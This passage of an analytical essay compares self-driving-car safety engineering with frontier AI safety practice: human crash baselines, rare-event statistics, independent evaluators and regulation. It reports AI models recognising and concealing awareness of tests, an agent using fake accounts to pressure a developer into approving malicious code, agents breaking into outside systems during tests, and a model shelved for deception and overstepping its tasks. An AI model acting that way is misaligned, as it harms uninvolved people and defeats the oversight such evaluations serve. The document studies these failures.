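Developers that wanted assurance skills would recruit from industries that already had them. OpenAI did this when it hired Khlaaf, but she stayed for less than a year. In early 2026, it chose Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as its new head of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Frontier AI now has its own safety specialists, so developers have less need to recruit from other industries.

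For its robotics work, OpenAI has looked beyond the car industry for safety engineers. In a 2026 advertisement for a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, it said it preferred candidates who had developed hazard analyses or safety cases and knew the standards for industrial machinery. A robot can injure someone standing next to it, so established safety engineering methods apply with little change. The advertisement mentions automotive, medical device and aerospace experience, and an engineer from any of these industries might know how to write a safety case.

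## Which differences explain what was not taken over?

The simplest explanation for why frontier developers left out so much of road safety practice is that cars, unlike chatbots, can hit people. Steven Shladover, who has studied automated transport for more than 50 years, made a similar argument in early 2024 in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*. He wrote that there are "fundamental differences" between language models, which turn words into sentences, and machines that drive on public roads. Because driving software can kill its passengers and anyone nearby, he wanted it to be far more dependable than a language model in a phone app.

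Human drivers set a high standard. By Shladover's figures, Americans have a fatal crash about once in 3.6 million hours of driving (411 years of driving day and night) and an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours (seven years).

Missy Cummings thinks self-driving cars offer lessons about language models because both make statistical guesses, whether about the next steering input or the next word. In her IEEE Spectrum article, she describes a Cruise robotaxi that started a left turn in June 2022 and then braked in the middle of the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, but that car was going too fast to turn, and the two collided. Cummings concludes that learned systems handle uncertainty badly, and she expects the same of language models. She also warns that models need maintenance as the world changes, and that a sensible safety feature can cause trouble on a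 larger scale. For example, Cruise's cars stopped when they lost their connection, and about 20 of them once trapped another driver.

Cummings mostly compares how language models and self-driving cars work, while Shladover mostly compares what happens when they fail. Cummings agreed with him about the stakes, writing that a language model may give you nonsense but a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now that language models act as agents and one has broken into another company. Her claim that language models can't cope with missing information is also dated, since an agent can now look up much of the information it lacks. The two also want similar rules. Cummings would have regulators set operating limits and issue permits for AI, and Shladover would have them approve safety cases before driverless cars go into service.

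In the Center for Auto Safety's two-part podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Philip Koopman, the principal author of UL 4600, applies the lessons from robotaxis to any machine with learned software inside it, which he calls embodied AI. He says the general lessons hold for anything that uses AI. One of his examples is a Waymo car that hit a utility pole in an alley. Its software had wrongly classed such poles as safe to hit, and testing had missed the mistake because poles usually stand behind a kerb, which the car avoided. People hit poles too, but for different reasons, so engineers who assume that what is hard for them is also hard for a machine will test the wrong things.

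Koopman is more sceptical of language models, because they produce statistically plausible text without any notion of truth. But that makes the lessons about testing more important for them. The difference in stakes is also shrinking, so it can't fully explain why developers left out so much of self-driving car safety practice.

### A human driver to compare with

Waymo can compare its cars with a record of how often people cause the same harm, and no frontier developer has such a record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from the company, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured someone, seriously injured someone or set off an airbag. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections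 was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The cars were not significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types.

Waymo has since applied much the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

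An independent study found a smaller but still large improvement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than people did over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

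Even for cars, a human baseline takes a lot of work to construct. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a robotaxi with a rate of three would compare well with human drivers in San Francisco and poorly with those in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Its comparison excludes freeways and includes little or no snow. Human drivers also fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo has to estimate the missing ones.

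The average driver may be the wrong standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this objection in its headline, and the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In some of its other research, Waymo uses as its standard a sober driver who is always watching the road, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

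Deaths remain too rare to compare. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

#### The same calculation for conversations

Nobody has a human baseline for the worst harms a language model might cause, such as helping someone start a pandemic. A developer can still use Kalra and Paddock's formula to calculate how many conversations without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, that the risk per conversation is below a chosen limit. The number is about three divided by that limit. The table assumes a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day.

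| Highest acceptable rate | Conversations needed without the harm | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 30 days |
| 1 in 365 billion, or one every ten years | 1.1 trillion | 30 years |

Language models build up experience far faster than cars, so a developer can quickly measure failures as rare as one in a billion, provided it can recognise them. That rate would still be far too high for catastrophes, since a service used 100 million times a day would have one every ten days.

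More users wouldn't shorten the 30 years. If the number of conversations doubled, the developer would have to halve the acceptable rate per conversation to keep to one catastrophe a decade, and would then need twice as many conversations to show it had met that rate. A car company with twice as many cars can collect its evidence in half the time, because regulators compare it with human drivers by the mile, and people also have more crashes when they drive more.

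The formula is also valid only if the developer notices each harm. A crash is hard to miss, but a conversation that helps an attacker may look like a request for homework help, and the attack may come a year later.

The incident rate also depends on which transcripts the developer counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth case and widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, but found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which makes Claude look about 2,500 times safer. But the first stage of the wider search flagged fewer than 2% of the transcripts for signs of internet access, so in most of the others Claude probably had no chance to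 break into anything.

#### What the missing yardstick doesn't explain

A language model developer doesn't need a human baseline to make a structured argument for safety. Car companies began writing safety cases several years before Waymo published its 2023 comparison with human drivers, and British nuclear engineers wrote theirs without a human baseline.

Some comparisons don't need a measure of use, such as mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. This method can show which kinds of crash make up a larger share for driverless cars than for human drivers, but not how often the cars crash. A regulator could do the same with AI incidents if developers reported enough of them.

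The lack of a standard measure therefore explains why nobody can give a convincing rate for AI catastrophes, but it is a poor reason for developers not to publish how many hours their agents run or how often those agents damage a customer's files.

Another objection to Kalra and Paddock's approach is that it ignores what engineers knew about the car before road testing. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first, so the better question is how much the test miles add to the confidence engineers already have. The same reasoning could spare a language model developer the 30-year wait, but much of the developer's earlier confidence in a model comes from tests.

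### Models that recognise tests

A language model might behave better if it suspects a test, whereas a self-driving car on a test track doesn't brake more carefully when engineers are watching. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

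Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 such tests. If every test counts as evidence about ordinary use, we can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if in 960 of them the model considered that it might be in a test, and it always behaves well when it considers this, only the other 40 are evidence about ordinary use. With the same confidence, those 40 show only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time.

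This is a pessimistic assumption, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would have. In the post, cheema distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its written principles for Claude. If a developer could show that a model had it, the 96% figure would matter much less.

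The calculation could also be too optimistic, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions.

Testers need to look inside a model to find out whether its awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get this kind of access, because a model that can deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless until its release. Evaluators could then use steering (changing the model's internal activity as it runs) to make it less suspicious and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its argument about misalignment, the possibility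 that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

#### An attack during a test

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. It used fake accounts to pressure a software developer uninvolved in the test into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

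*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So its belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain, let alone excuse, what it did.

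Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If a car no longer hit dummies after a software update, its engineers would still have to check that it braked for real pedestrians, but they wouldn't have to ask whether it had braked because it knew it was being tested.

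#### Bad results still count

Test awareness mainly weakens good results as evidence of safety. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A test can therefore still give a developer a reason to hold a model back, but it is much less useful for justifying a release, which is what a safety case has to do.

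In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can notice a test without being programmed to. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of cars driving on ordinary roads, and that approach is still relevant to language models.

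Test awareness, a language model's ability to tell when it is being tested, makes it harder for developers to write a convincing safety case. It is also a reason to watch how the model behaves in real use, which is the purpose of safety performance indicators and incident reports. Test awareness therefore can't explain why developers didn't adopt those two practices.

### People who mean harm

Frontier developers worry a great deal about terrorists and criminals, who play little part in most road safety work. In the second part of the Center for Auto Safety interview, Koopman points out that traditional safety standards assume a defined use in a defined environment and don't deal with misuse and abuse.

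Regulators have sometimes dealt with misuse by drivers. Shladover describes a recall that Tesla agreed to in December 2023, after NHTSA found that Autopilot had inadequate safeguards against misuse. Ford and General Motors used infrared cameras to check that drivers were watching the road, but Tesla did not, and it let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla responded to the recall by adding warnings, but Shladover wanted regulators to make it restrict where Autopilot works.

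Those drivers trusted their cars too much, but they weren't trying to crash, and hazards such as fog don't adapt to a car's weaknesses. Someone attacking a language model looks for the situations in which a safeguard fails, so the safeguard's average performance can be misleading. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of attempts to get help with a weapon. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They can then share the wording that worked, and the filter may fail almost every time until the developer fixes it.

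Malicious users help to explain why safety frameworks borrow so much from computer security, including red teams and protection for a model's weights. They also make the calculation for conversations less reliable, because a month without a successful attack shows little if nobody skilled was trying.

But several of the worst known incidents of 2026 didn't involve a malicious user. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute both ran legitimate cybersecurity tests, and in each case an agent attacked outsiders. Road safety methods suit such failures quite well. An engineer doing a hazard analysis would ask what happens if the test environment turns out to be connected to the internet.

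Koopman also thinks teams need both kinds of expertise. He says a team must understand safety engineering, security, machine learning and human factors, and he includes security because an attacker can make an otherwise safe machine dangerous. His example for human factors is a Waymo car that asked a remote assistant whether a traffic light was red. The assistant wrongly answered that it was green, the car drove on, and someone on a light motorcycle fell while trying to avoid it. A tired programmer could approve an agent's command just as carelessly, with no attacker involved. The risk of deliberate misuse is therefore a weak reason to leave out road safety methods, though it is a good reason to add security methods to them.

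### Who can stop a release

A robotaxi company needs the DMV's permission to carry passengers in California, and according to Inside Global Tech, the rules give the DMV substantial discretion over whether to grant it. The DMV can also require a company to explain risky behaviour by its cars. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Companies have a strong reason to answer, because the DMV can suspend their permits, as it did with Cruise.

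American developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

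This is the best evidence that a developer can stop without a regulator's order. OpenAI presumably gave up some revenue, and it let competitors move ahead for a few weeks. But OpenAI had also written the standards, run the tests and judged the results. If it had released the model anyway, outsiders might never have learned how close the decision was. Waymo also runs most of its own tests, but in California it has to convince regulators.

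#### Bank examiners

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside a bank and monitor how it manages its risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

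A bank examiner is a better comparison for this work than a vehicle inspector, who checks a finished car against a fixed standard. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, during development, and an inspector who saw only the finished model would miss them. The comparison also suggests that Anthropic had banking rather than cars in mind when it designed the arrangement.

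But a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds. Access can still be useful without that power. While assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such state law. An audit could show that a company had ignored its own safety framework. But developers release models much more often than once a year, so an auditor may find the problem only after the public has been using the model for months. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier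 developers".

#### How much power explains

Differences in power fit what developers left out better than the other three explanations do. Car companies filed disengagement and crash reports because regulators required them to, and frontier developers, who had no such obligation, published no regular equivalent of either. Uber, Aurora and Waymo voluntarily published their approaches to safety cases years before California required a safety case, and language model developers have also taken up the idea voluntarily, at least in part. The operational design domain (ODD) is an exception, because language models are so general that developers would find it difficult to adopt even if a regulator ordered them to.

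A regulator can also use its power badly. Illinois could require its auditors to count every interruption of a coding agent, and developers would comply. But the counts would be no easier to interpret than the disengagement reports California collected for more than a decade.
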